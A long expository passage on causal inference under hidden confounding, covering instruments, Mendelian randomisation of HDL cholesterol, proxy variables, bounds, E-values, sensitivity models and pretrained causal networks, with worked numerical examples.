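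Do-calculus is complete only relative to what a graph can express. A graph shows which variables may influence which others, but not whether the relationships are linear or whether a treatment has the opposite effect on some people. Do-calculus finds no formula for the effect in the instrument graph or the proxy graph, but both methods recover it by adding an assumption that the graph does not contain. The rules also depend on the graph being correct and cannot detect errors in it.

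### Instruments

An instrument W changes X, shares no cause with Y, and affects Y only through X. A lottery that decides who gets an offer of treatment is the standard example, and economists have also used the leniency of the judge who happens to receive a case. Let W, Z, E and F be independent with variance 1, and let

```
X = W + Z + E
Y = 0.2X + 0.5Z + F

regression slope = Cov(X,Y) / Var(X)   = (0.2 × 3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.367
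instrument ratio = Cov(W,Y) / Cov(W,X) = 0.2 / 1             = 0.2
```

The ratio is correct because W is unrelated to Z and F, so it covaries with Y only through its effect on X. This also assumes that the effect is linear and the same for everyone.

The ratio becomes unreliable when W has little effect on X. Suppose X = 0.05W + Z + E and the analyst has 1,000 cases. The sample covariance of W and X is then about 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.045, so the ratio's denominator may well be close to zero or have the wrong sign. Part of that covariance comes from a chance association between W and Z, which pulls the estimate towards the confounded regression slope.

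More cases solve this problem, but they do not remove the bias that arises if W has a small direct effect on Y. If Y includes an extra 0.02W, the ratio with the strong instrument is 0.22, close to the true effect of 0.2. With the weak instrument, it is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, three times the true effect.

Effects usually differ between people, and the ratio then describes only some of them. For example, a random letter (W = 1) might invite people to take a treatment that 30% of the population would take anyway, 40% would never take, and 30% would take only if they got the letter. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses this sort of encouragement design to discuss instruments. The letter raises uptake from 30% to 60%. If the treatment raises the probability of Y by 0.2 among the people who respond to the letter, the letter raises Y by 0.06 overall, and the ratio is 0.06/0.3 = 0.2. The letter doesn't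 change what anyone else does, so the data can't show how the treatment affects them. The effect might be 0.5 among those who take the treatment anyway and −0.1 among those who refuse it, which would make the average over everybody 0.17.

Estimating even this local effect requires that the letter causes nobody to do the opposite of what it suggests. If 40% of people take the treatment because of the letter and have an effect of 0.2, and 10% refuse it because of the letter and have an effect of 0.5, the ratio is (0.08 − 0.05)/0.3 = 0.1, which is lower than the effect in either group. The data do not show who refuses because of the letter, since each person is observed either with the letter or without it.

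The main unverifiable assumption, though, is the exclusion restriction, that W affects Y only through X. *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators (2021)* uses the same term for the front-door assumption that X affects Y only through M. Data can occasionally refute the restriction for an instrument. If the letters changed nobody's treatment but recipients still recovered more often than others, the letters must have affected recovery some other way. Statisticians have also derived inequalities that detect less obvious violations. An instrument that passes these tests may still be invalid.

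### HDL cholesterol and heart disease

People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) combined cohort studies and found that an increase of one standard deviation in HDL cholesterol was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 0.62). HDL cholesterol could be preventing heart attacks, but people with low levels also tend to have obesity, high blood pressure and insulin resistance, which damage the arteries in other ways.

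Voight and colleagues used genes as instruments, a method called Mendelian randomisation. Which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits is a matter of chance, and the child inherits it long before any disease starts. About 2.6% of people carry a variant of the gene *LIPG* that makes an enzyme called endothelial lipase less active. Carriers had 0.14 mmol/L more HDL cholesterol, or 0.29 standard deviations. They did not differ significantly from other people in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, triglycerides, blood pressure, weight or several other risk factors. If the association between HDL cholesterol and heart attacks were causal, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks:

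```
expected odds ratio:  0.62^0.29 = 0.87
observed odds ratio:  0.99   (95% interval 0.88 to 1.11)
```

The observed figure comes from 20 studies with 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not. The team also combined 14 common variants that appeared to affect only HDL cholesterol. One standard deviation more HDL cholesterol from these variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.26. To check the method, they did the same for LDL cholesterol, which randomised trials had already shown to cause heart disease. One standard deviation more LDL cholesterol was associated with an odds ratio of 1.54 in the cohorts and 2.13 in the genetic analysis, so the method could detect a known effect.

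The HDL result was less decisive than it may seem. Rescaling the *LIPG* odds ratios to one standard deviation, by dividing their logarithms by 0.29, gives an interval of about 0.64 to 1.43, which only just excludes the 0.62 from the cohorts.

Drug companies had meanwhile tested the same hypothesis. Niacin raises HDL cholesterol by 14% to 20%, but adding it to a statin did not reduce cardiovascular events and caused serious side effects, according to *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*. Other drugs block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to the particles that clog arteries. The table below shows the average changes in cholesterol from *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*, a review of 15 trials with 79,961 participants. The last column gives the result of each drug's large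 outcome trial.

| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +52% | −20% | More cardiovascular events and deaths |
| Dalcetrapib | +29% | −1% | No significant difference |
| Evacetrapib | +132% | −37% | No significant difference |
| Anacetrapib | +130% | −38% | Fewer major coronary events |

In ILLUMINATE, a trial of torcetrapib in 15,067 patients, HDL cholesterol rose by 72% on the drug, but *Unravelling HDL* gives a hazard ratio of 1.25 for cardiovascular events, a 25% higher rate than in the comparison group. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoproteins in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that the trial ended early, after 49 cardiovascular deaths on torcetrapib and 35 in the comparison group.

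A randomised trial shows the effect of the drug. Using the drug as an instrument to estimate the effect of HDL cholesterol also requires the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the drug affects the outcome only through HDL. Torcetrapib violates it, because researchers later found that the drug's particular chemical structure raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone. *Obicetrapib* reports that later drugs of the class do not have this problem. Anacetrapib violates the restriction in the other direction. It reduced coronary events among 30,449 patients followed for a median of 4.1 years, but it also lowered LDL cholesterol, and *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes the benefit to a fall in apolipoprotein B, the protein on the artery-clogging particles.

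Dalcetrapib comes closest to a clean instrument, since it hardly changed LDL cholesterol. In its outcome trial, HDL cholesterol rose by 40% with no significant link to cardiovascular events (reviewed in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes*). For a patient who starts at about 1 mmol/L, that is a rise of 0.4 mmol/L, which should have lowered the odds of a heart attack by about 30% if the association in Voight and colleagues' cohorts were causal.

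Until then, both the genetic studies and the drug trials had suggested that the association between HDL cholesterol and coronary disease was mostly confounded, but larger genetic datasets complicated this conclusion. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, repeated the *LIPG* analysis with 122,733 cases of coronary disease and 424,528 controls, and found an odds ratio of 0.90 for the variant, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.95. This is equivalent to 0.64 per standard deviation of HDL cholesterol, almost the same as the association in the cohorts. The null result of 2012 was also compatible with an odds ratio of 0.90.

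Variants of two other genes, *LCAT* and *LIPC*, also raise HDL cholesterol, but their carriers had more disease, with an odds ratio of 1.28 per standard deviation. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* lists further contradictions, such as a rare variant of *SCARB1* that raises both HDL cholesterol and the risk of disease. If HDL cholesterol had a single effect on the arteries and every gene were a valid instrument, the odds ratios would differ only by sampling error.

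Many of these genes are probably invalid instruments. Thomas and colleagues found that 47% of the variants that affect HDL cholesterol also affect triglycerides, and 31% affect weight, diabetes or blood pressure. Only six variants passed a strict filter for such side effects. The *LIPG* variant had seemed to affect only HDL cholesterol among 25,012 people, but far larger samples showed that it also raises triglycerides and triglyceride-rich particles (*Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins*). Those particles promote artery disease, so they cannot explain why carriers have less of it, but the example shows that a variant can appear to have no side effects because the sample is too small to detect them.

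A partial remedy is to estimate the effects of HDL cholesterol, LDL cholesterol and triglycerides together, by regressing each variant's effect on disease against its effects on all three. Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014) did this with 185 variants in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions* and concluded that HDL cholesterol may protect after all. Thomas and colleagues' version gave an odds ratio of 0.86 per standard deviation, which on a logarithmic scale is about a third of the association in the cohorts. The method allows for side effects only on the traits the analyst includes.

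Thomas and colleagues think that HDL cholesterol stands in for the rate at which HDL carries cholesterol away from the artery wall, which nobody measured in these studies. A gene or drug that speeds up this process may protect the heart, while one that loads more cholesterol into each HDL particle may not. If so, setting HDL cholesterol to a given level has no definite effect, because the result depends on how someone raises it. The trials are still useful to doctors because none of the drugs that raised HDL cholesterol without much change in LDL cholesterol prevented heart attacks.

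Genes and drugs can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) notes that human genetics had long supported lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, as a cause of heart disease. In a trial of 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease, presented in November 2026, the drug pelacarsen lowered the particle by 78% but did not change the time to a major cardiovascular event, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). One possible reason is that a gene acts from birth, while the drug started after the disease had developed. The genetic ratio would then correctly estimate the effect of lifelong exposure but be a poor guide to treatment late in life.

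### Two proxies for the hidden cause

Now suppose the dataset has imperfect records of Z. In the mixed model, where the effect is 0.2, adjusting for a single record that is wrong in 20% of cases left a difference of 0.53. A second record with independent errors is enough to recover the 0.2.

Let S and T each copy Z with flip probability 0.2, independently of one another and of everything else. The analyst splits the cases by X and S, and calculates in each group how often T and Y are 1:

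| | Share with T = 1 | Share with Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1, S = 1 | 78.4% | 83.6% |
| X = 1, S = 0 | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| X = 0, S = 1 | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| X = 0, S = 0 | 21.6% | 16.4% |

Among cases with the same X, the two shares differ between S = 1 and S = 0 only because the proportion with Z = 1 differs. Both shares are straight-line functions of that hidden proportion, so they are also straight-line functions of each other. When X = 1, the share with Y = 1 rises by 14.0 points as the share with T = 1 rises by 16.8, which is a slope of 0.833. In the whole population T is 1 half the time, so the analyst follows the line to that point:

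```
P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.696 + 0.833 × (0.5 − 0.615) = 0.60
P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.304 + 0.833 × (0.5 − 0.385) = 0.40
```

These are the true values, and the calculation never used the error rate of 20%.

Kuroki and Pearl had shown in 2014 that two independent proxies can be enough. Their method first recovers the error rates and then corrects for them, which in general requires that neither proxy affects Y. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that the error rates are unnecessary. If Z, S and T each have k categories, then

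```
P(y|do(x)) = P(y|S,x) · P(T|S,x)⁻¹ · P(T)
```

where P(y|S,x) is a row of k probabilities, P(T|S,x) a k × k matrix and P(T) a column. For k = 2 this is the straight-line calculation above. S may affect X, and T may affect Y, but S must not affect Y except through X and Z, and T must have no link to X or S except through Z. (In Kuroki and Cai (2012), *The Evaluation of Causal Effects in Studies with an Unobserved Exposure/Outcome Variable*, similar algebra handles a treatment or outcome that researchers can measure only through proxies.)

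The matrix must be invertible. For binary variables this means that S and T are correlated among cases with the same X, which an analyst can check. In the example the shares with T = 1 differ by 16.8 points, and if they were equal the matrix would not be invertible. But the check can't detect whether Z has more categories than the proxies. If Z had three values, two binary proxies could pass the check and still give a wrong answer.

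For a continuous Z, the corresponding requirement is called completeness, which has nothing to do with the completeness of do-calculus. It says that for each x,

```
if  E[g(Z) | S=s, X=x] = 0  for every s,   then  g(Z) = 0
```

In other words, any variation in the distribution of Z must be reflected in S. This condition fails if S depends only on the magnitude of Z and not its sign. We can then construct a function g that is positive on one side of zero and negative on the other, so that it averages to zero for every value of S. If the sign of Z affects X and Y, S cannot help remove that confounding. Miao and colleagues also need a similar condition linking S to T. No dataset can verify the first condition directly, because Z is hidden.

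With completeness in place, the analyst looks for a function h that solves

```
P(y|s,x)    = ∫ h(t,x,y) f(t|s,x) dt     for every s
P(y|do(x))  = ∫ h(t,x,y) f(t) dt
```

There may be several solutions, but each gives the same effect. Finding one from a finite sample is difficult in general, though simple if all the variables are jointly normal. The analyst then fits two regressions, one of Y on S and X and one of T on S and X:

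```
Y ≈ α₀ + α₁S + α₂X
T ≈ β₀ + β₁S + β₂X
effect = α₂ − α₁β₂/β₁
```

In the linear model with b = c = 1 and no effect of X, the regression slope was 0.5. If S and T each equal Z plus noise of variance 1, then α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are all 1/3. Adjusting for S alone lowers the slope to 0.33, while the formula gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

Proxies that are too coarse to identify the effect may still be good enough to test whether there is one. If X had no effect in the binary example, all four rows of the table would lie on one line, but they lie on two parallel lines 0.2 apart. Miao and colleagues turn this into a significance test, which can work with a single proxy if X has more categories than Z.

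Whether proxies can recover the effect depends on where they sit in the graph, as the night-light studies illustrate. If parental myopia is Z and no one recorded it, T might be the eyesight of an older sibling, since a lamp in this child's room cannot affect it. S might be whether a grandparent was nearsighted. But parents who light one nursery probably lit the other as well. If light does harm the eyes, this links the sibling's eyesight to this child's lighting by a path that bypasses the parents' genes. T is therefore invalid if the effect the study was meant to detect is real.

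## Bounding the effect when a hidden common cause is possible

An analyst who suspects a hidden common cause often has no mediator, instrument or pair of proxies to correct for it. The analyst then cannot identify the effect of X on Y, but the data still rule out some values, and assumptions about the strength of the hidden cause can rule out more.

### Bounds without assumptions

Divide the cases by the value of X they happened to have. If someone sets X to x for everyone, nothing changes for the cases that already had X = x, so their Y stays as recorded. The data contain no information about what would happen to the others, and anything from none to all of them could have Y = y:

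```
P(y|do(x)) = P(x,y) + P(X≠x) × (unknown share between 0 and 1)

so   P(x,y) ≤ P(y|do(x)) ≤ P(x,y) + P(X≠x)
```

In the running table, 40% of cases have X = 1 and Y = 1, and 10% have X = 0 and Y = 1. This gives

```
0.4 ≤ P(Y=1|do(X=1)) ≤ 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9
0.1 ≤ P(Y=1|do(X=0)) ≤ 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6

lowest effect:   0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2
highest effect:  0.9 − 0.1 =  0.8
```

The four models that produced the running table have effects of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.12, all within this range. The range has width 1 for any binary X and Y, because the interval for do(X=1) is as wide as the share of cases with X = 0, the interval for do(X=0) is as wide as the share with X = 1, and the two shares add up to 1.

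The range also always includes zero, because X may have affected nobody in any dataset. If a case has X = 1 and Y = 1, Y might have been 1 anyway or X might have caused it, so the effect of X on that case is 0 or 1. The effect is also 0 or 1 if X and Y are both 0. If X and Y differ, it is 0 or −1. The average effect is therefore at most the share of cases in which X and Y agree (0.8) and at least minus the share in which they differ (−0.2).

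James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990 derived these bounds independently, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015). Without data the effect could be anything from −1 to 1, so the data cut the range in half. Collecting more cases does not narrow it further. If Y is a number between two known limits, the width is the distance between those limits, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows. If Y has no limits, the effect is also unbounded. If X is continuous, almost no case has exactly the value x, so P(X≠x) is 1 and the bounds do not rule out any values.

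*Causal Gaussian Processes for Robust Treatment Effect Evaluation with Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, Chen and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example of how much causal models that fit the same data can disagree about an effect when the variables are continuous. Let Z be a hidden standard normal variable, with X = −Z/2 and Y = −X² + Z². Since Z² = 4X², the recorded points lie exactly on the curve Y = 3X², and a quadratic regression would fit them perfectly. But if someone sets X to x, the mean of Y is 1 − x², which decreases as x moves away from 0, while 3x² increases. A second model, with the same X but Y = ¾Z², produces the same points, and in that model X has no effect on Y.

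Further assumptions narrow the range. If X never lowers Y for anyone, the effect in the running table lies between 0 and 0.8. The textbook also mentions the assumption that treatments are chosen by comparing their outcomes. Suppose Y = 1 is recovery and doctors always choose the better option for each patient, or either option when both are equally good. A patient who did not recover would then not have recovered with the other option either, so X can have mattered only to patients who recovered. The effect then lies between −0.1 and 0.4, which excludes the raw difference of 0.6. An analyst needs evidence from outside the table to know whether doctors choose that well.

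### Cornfield's argument and the E-value

One can also ask how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to produce the whole association. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a person's constitution might lead both to smoking and to lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a figure cited in the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong Fisher's proposed common cause would have to be to explain that difference.

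Suppose that X has no effect, and that a binary Z multiplies the risk of Y by r. Let p₁ be the share with Z = 1 among cases with X = 1, and let p₀ be the share among cases with X = 0. The observed risk ratio is then

```
P(Y=1|X=1) / P(Y=1|X=0) = (1 + (r − 1)p₁) / (1 + (r − 1)p₀)
```

The numerator is at most r and the denominator at least 1, so the ratio cannot exceed r. It cannot exceed p₁/p₀ either. Without the two 1s the fraction would equal p₁/p₀, and adding 1 to the numerator and denominator moves it towards 1. Fisher's constitution would therefore have to raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had a plausible candidate. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, calls the paper a "deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis, but the inequality only gives the conditions a constitution would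 have to meet. The judgement that none could meet them came from knowledge about smokers.

*The impossible confounder* applies the same reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines, but only requires the product of the two risk ratios to be at least as large as the observed ratio. Under this looser condition, a hidden cause with two ratios of 2 could explain an observed ratio of 4, which Cornfield's inequalities rule out. The condition therefore understates how strong the hidden cause has to be, which favours the sceptic.

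Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele later sharpened the argument by considering both links at once. Write A for p₁/p₀ and replace p₀ with p₁/A in the formula above. The ratio grows with p₁, so it is largest when p₁ = 1:

```
largest ratio = r / (1 + (r − 1)/A) = A·r / (A + r − 1)

with A = r = E:   E² / (2E − 1) = RR,   so   E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))
```

VanderWeele and Ding named E the E-value in 2017. In the running table the risk ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so E = 4 + √12 ≈ 7.46. If both links are weaker than 7.46, the hidden cause cannot fully explain the association. If only one is weaker, the other must be stronger. With A = 5, for instance, r must be at least 16. In the purely confounded model both links are 0.8873/0.1127 ≈ 7.87, slightly above the minimum. For smoking, with a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is about 17.5.

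A large E-value is evidence only against confounding. In the Philadelphia study of night lights, the risk ratio for myopia between lamplight and darkness was 0.55/0.10 = 5.5. The E-value is about 10.5, so parental myopia could fully explain this ratio only if it had implausibly strong links to both the lighting and the child's myopia. Yet two later studies found almost no association. A large E-value does not rule out bias that arises because the families in a clinic differ from other families or because parents misreport how they lit the room.

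The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it adds no information beyond that ratio. Two studies with a risk ratio of 4 have the same E-value even if one adjusted for thirty good measurements and the other for none. The E-value restates the ratio as how strongly a hidden common cause would have to be associated with both the exposure and the outcome to fully explain it away. This helps a reader who knows the subject judge whether such a cause could exist.

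### Limiting the influence on X

An analyst who believes that a hidden cause exists but is not very strong can calculate a range for the effect. This requires a sensitivity model, which Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, define as the set of all distributions that match the observed data and keep the hidden confounding within a stated limit. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits the influence of the hidden cause on X. For cases with the same recorded variables, the odds of X = 1 may change by at most a factor Γ once the hidden cause is also known:

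```
1/Γ  ≤  (odds of X = 1 given recorded and hidden causes) / (odds given recorded causes)  ≤  Γ
```

With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and the back-door formula applies.

To see how the limit becomes a range, recall that inverse probability weighting counts each case with X = 1 as 1/e cases, where e is its probability of having X = 1. In the running table that probability is 0.5, so the weight is 2. With Γ = 2, a case's probability given its hidden cause can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, so its correct weight is between 1.5 and 3. The weights must still average 2, so that the weighted cases represent the whole population. Cases with X = 1 and Y = 0 make up 10% of the table, and after weighting they represent between 15% and 30% of the population:

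```
P(Y=1|do(X=1)):  from 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.70   to  1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.85
P(Y=1|do(X=0)):  from 0.1 × 1.5  = 0.15   to  0.1 × 3       = 0.30

effect:          from 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40   to  0.85 − 0.15   = 0.70
```

Repeating the calculation for other limits gives

| Limit Γ | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 9 | −0.11 | 0.78 |
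| none | −0.20 | 0.80 |

An effect of zero becomes possible at Γ = 4, even though the purely confounded model, in which Z multiplies or divides the odds of X = 1 by 7.87, is well outside that limit. This is because the marginal sensitivity model restricts only the hidden cause's link to X, so at Γ = 4 it also allows a hidden cause that determines Y completely. Such a cause is exactly four times as common among cases with X = 1 as among cases with X = 0, the smallest ratio that Cornfield's inequality permits.

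*Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) limits the outcome instead, assuming that its risk stays between m and M for every combination of X and the hidden cause. The unknown share in the first formula then lies between m and M instead of between 0 and 1. With m = 0.1 and M = 0.9, the effect in the running table lies between −0.1 and 0.7. The width of this range is M − m. The range always includes zero, because each group's unseen risk could equal its observed risk, which also lies between m and M. A limit on the outcome alone therefore can't settle the sign of the effect.

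### Choosing the limit

Every row of the table above fits the data equally well, so the data cannot show which limit is right. Assuming that a hidden cause changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of 2 is weaker than assuming there is no hidden cause, but an analyst cannot verify either one. The analyst can instead report the limit at which the conclusion fails. For the running table, the effect is positive unless a hidden cause changes the odds of treatment fourfold, and readers can decide whether they believe such a cause exists.

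Calibration on recorded variables usually helps with that decision. The analyst pretends that one of them is hidden and measures how much it changes the odds of X. For example, *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the two sites that enrolled the most patients in a clinical trial. X is a cut in the muscle at the outlet of the bile duct, which doctors chose to make in only some patients. Among older women with a disorder of that muscle, 9 of 29 had the cut at the University of Michigan and 124 of 174 had it at Indiana University.

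```
odds of the cut, hospital ignored:   133 / 70 = 1.90
odds at Michigan:                      9 / 20 = 0.45    (4.2 times lower)
odds at Indiana:                     124 / 50 = 2.48    (1.3 times higher)
```

In this group, allowing for a hidden cause that mattered as much as the hospital would require Γ = 4.2. If the running table came from a setting like this, the analyst could not rule out an effect of zero.

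Calibration assumes that hidden causes resemble the recorded ones, but they may not. Researchers tend to record what they already know to be important, which would make the hidden causes weaker. But some causes go unrecorded because they are hard to write down. In the intensive-care study by Plečko and colleagues, ventilation still looked harmful after adjustment, apparently because doctors had responded to something nobody recorded. A limit calibrated on the organ-failure score might well have been too low. The benchmark also depends on which other variables are recorded. If two variables carry mostly the same information, leaving one out changes little, and the analyst will underestimate how much it matters.

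### Networks trained on simulated causal models

Since about 2025, researchers have trained neural networks to estimate effects directly from a dataset, without asking the user for a graph or a limit. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes the common recipe. The developers write a program that generates random structural causal models. For each model, they simulate an observational dataset, then set X from outside and simulate the result. They train the network to predict the result of the intervention from the observational dataset, penalising it by −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. After millions of these examples, they freeze the network. A user can then give it a new dataset and get a distribution over possible effects within seconds.

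The network cannot be trained on real data, because nobody knows the correct answer for them. It learns from the simulated models instead, so what it infers depends on their distribution, called the prior. Suppose the program generated only the purely causal and the purely confounded model, in equal numbers. Both produce the running table, so a perfectly trained network would give each a probability of one half, and its average estimate of the effect would be 0.3, which is correct under neither. If nine in ten simulated models were purely causal, the estimate would be 0.54. If the program never generated a hidden common cause, the estimate would be 0.6, and its uncertainty would shrink toward zero as cases accumulated. No amount of data on X and Y would make these estimates agree.

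In *Use What You Know* (2026), a trained network returned an equal mixture of the answers for the two directions when the data could not show whether X caused Y or Y caused X. When the researchers also supplied the correct direction, the network's output matched the true effect.

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a network of this kind on a prior that includes hidden common causes. It has 7.3 million parameters and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card. They tested it on more than 1,000 synthetic datasets from six types of graph, some of which call for back-door or front-door adjustment. The network received no graph, but its errors were similar to those of methods given the correct one, and significantly smaller than those of ordinary regression models, double machine learning and other standard estimators. A twin network trained on the same simulated models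 to predict Y without intervention also did worse, so training on simulated interventions helped.

When the effect was identifiable, Do-PFN was slightly under-confident, with ranges wider than necessary. One of the six graphs has an unrecorded common cause that makes the effect unidentifiable. On that graph, Do-PFN's ranges were wide but calibrated, so the true values fell within them about as often as they should. It also had the smallest errors of the methods compared. Robertson and colleagues think it used traces that the simulated equations leave in the data, much as a residual that depends on X can reveal that a linear model is wrong when the noise is not normal. Such traces exist only if the real mechanisms resemble the simulated ones, and the running table has none.

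The calibration result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test datasets came from the same kind of generator as the training data. A network that has learned its prior well will be calibrated on samples from that prior. Robertson and colleagues say that performance on real data depends critically on whether the prior captures real causal complexity. Even their two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions, had outcomes simulated from an agreed causal graph.

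Other developers restrict the prior so that every effect in it is identifiable. CausalPFN was trained only on models in which the recorded variables include all the common causes, which is another form of the back-door assumption. Its developers proved that its estimate converges to the true effect if and only if the effect is identifiable among the models in the prior. CausalFM has separate networks for back-door, front-door and instrument settings, so the user chooses a type of graph by choosing one of the three networks.

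Stith and colleagues compared all three on data from an American job-training study, with simulated outcomes that depended only on the treatment and recorded variables. The table gives the error in the estimated average effect as a share of the true effect for two comparison groups.

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% |
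| Inverse probability weighting | 15% | 8% |

Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank the effect almost to zero. Caution about hidden causes cannot fully explain this, because the version of CausalFM tested assumed there were none. CausalPFN took a median of 18 seconds, compared with about half an hour for most of the tuned conventional estimators. The benchmark has no hidden common causes, which is the setting CausalPFN was built for, and Cresswell is also one of CausalPFN's developers.

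An outside test of CausalPFN was less favourable. Mourao and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of each size from the bile-duct records, and as many from the records of breast cancer patients in Rotterdam, with every common cause measured. With 1,000 cases, CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 54.3% of the time in the bile-duct simulations and 67.6% in the breast cancer ones. Adjustment with a plain logistic regression reached 94.5% and 95.4%. In the bile-duct simulations, CausalPFN's coverage fell from 76.3% at 200 cases to 54.3% at 1,000 because its intervals narrowed around an estimate that stayed about 0.03 too high, a bias about half the size of the true effect of −0.062.

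Stith and colleagues point out that Mourao and colleagues may not have applied CausalPFN's separate calibration step. They also cite work that found a bias in some of these networks, perhaps because their priors contain mostly weak confounding. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) note in *CausalProfiler* that simulated benchmarks contain their designers' assumptions, which can favour certain methods, and that small changes to the simulation can reorder the rankings.

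*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) describes a network that outputs a score meant to warn users when an effect is not identifiable. The paper cautions that the score is no formal guarantee, since an identifiable and an unidentifiable structure can produce datasets with identical distributions. The running table would get the same score whether the purely causal or the purely confounded model produced it. Networks that output a graph instead of an effect have similar limits, and according to *CDFM* (2026), they do not remove the need for assumptions.

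An analyst who draws a graph has to defend each missing arrow, and a critic can point to one that should be there. With a pretrained network, a user who wants to dispute the same assumptions has to read the code that generated the training data, which sets how often hidden causes occur, how strong they typically are, and the shapes of the equations.

### Networks that output ranges

*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) avoids part of this problem with a prior that covers every causal model whose recorded variables are discrete. This is possible because a hidden cause of discrete variables never needs more than a fixed number of values. For binary X and Y in the mixed graph it needs eight, because a case can have X = 0 or X = 1 and its Y can respond to X in four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The prior draws a random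 graph and then random probabilities for these eight types, so that no model is excluded in advance.

Bellot and Dhir prove that, as the dataset grows, the output of a perfectly trained network converges to the prior restricted to the models that fit the data. The range of effects with any probability at all then converges to the true bounds. We can check this by hand for the running table if the graph is mixed. The 40% of cases with X = 1 and Y = 1 must be a mixture of "always 1" and "same as X", and the other three groups are mixtures of two types in the same way. The data determine the size of each group but not how it divides. If all divisions are equally likely,

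```
effect = (share "same as X") − (share "opposite of X")

possible range:             −0.2 to 0.8
average:                     0.3
central 95% of probability:  −0.02 to 0.62
probability of an effect below zero:  3.6%
```

The ends of the range are the no-assumption bounds, and the prior determines how probability is distributed between them. With the same data and range, a prior that favours lopsided divisions would raise the probability of a negative effect to as much as 19%, and one that favours even divisions would lower it almost to zero. A user who reads the 95% interval as a bound would wrongly exclude effects between 0.62 and 0.8. The guarantee holds only for the interval that contains all the probability, and its ends are hard to learn because values near them are rare in training. In this example, effects within 0.05 of the lower end have a probability of about 0.02%.

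In their experiment with two binary variables, Bellot and Dhir compared the network with a Gibbs sampler, a standard method that draws many candidate models one after another. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

| | Cases | Coverage | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 10 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 4 ms |
| Network | 400 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 25 ms |
| Gibbs sampler | 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1,053 ms |
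| Gibbs sampler | 400 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1,521 ms |

The network was much faster and, in small samples, gave narrower ranges with almost the same coverage. But the exact formula for two binary variables is already known, so the method would be more useful in larger systems, where the number of types grows very quickly. If each variable depends on all the earlier ones and one hidden cause affects them all, three binary variables need 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 types and four need 32,768.

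Javurek and colleagues conclude that a network should learn only the ends of the range, since the data contain no information about where inside it the effect lies. The user supplies a dataset and chooses a limit Γ, and their network returns the lower and upper bounds of the marginal sensitivity model, each with its own uncertainty. They trained it for about 20 hours on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,024 cases each. On new simulated datasets, its 90% intervals contained the exact upper bound 90.3% of the time and the exact lower bound 89.5% of the time. Those datasets came from the same simulator as the training data, so the test does not show how accurate the bounds would be for hospital records.

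## Detecting hidden confounding from the shape of the data

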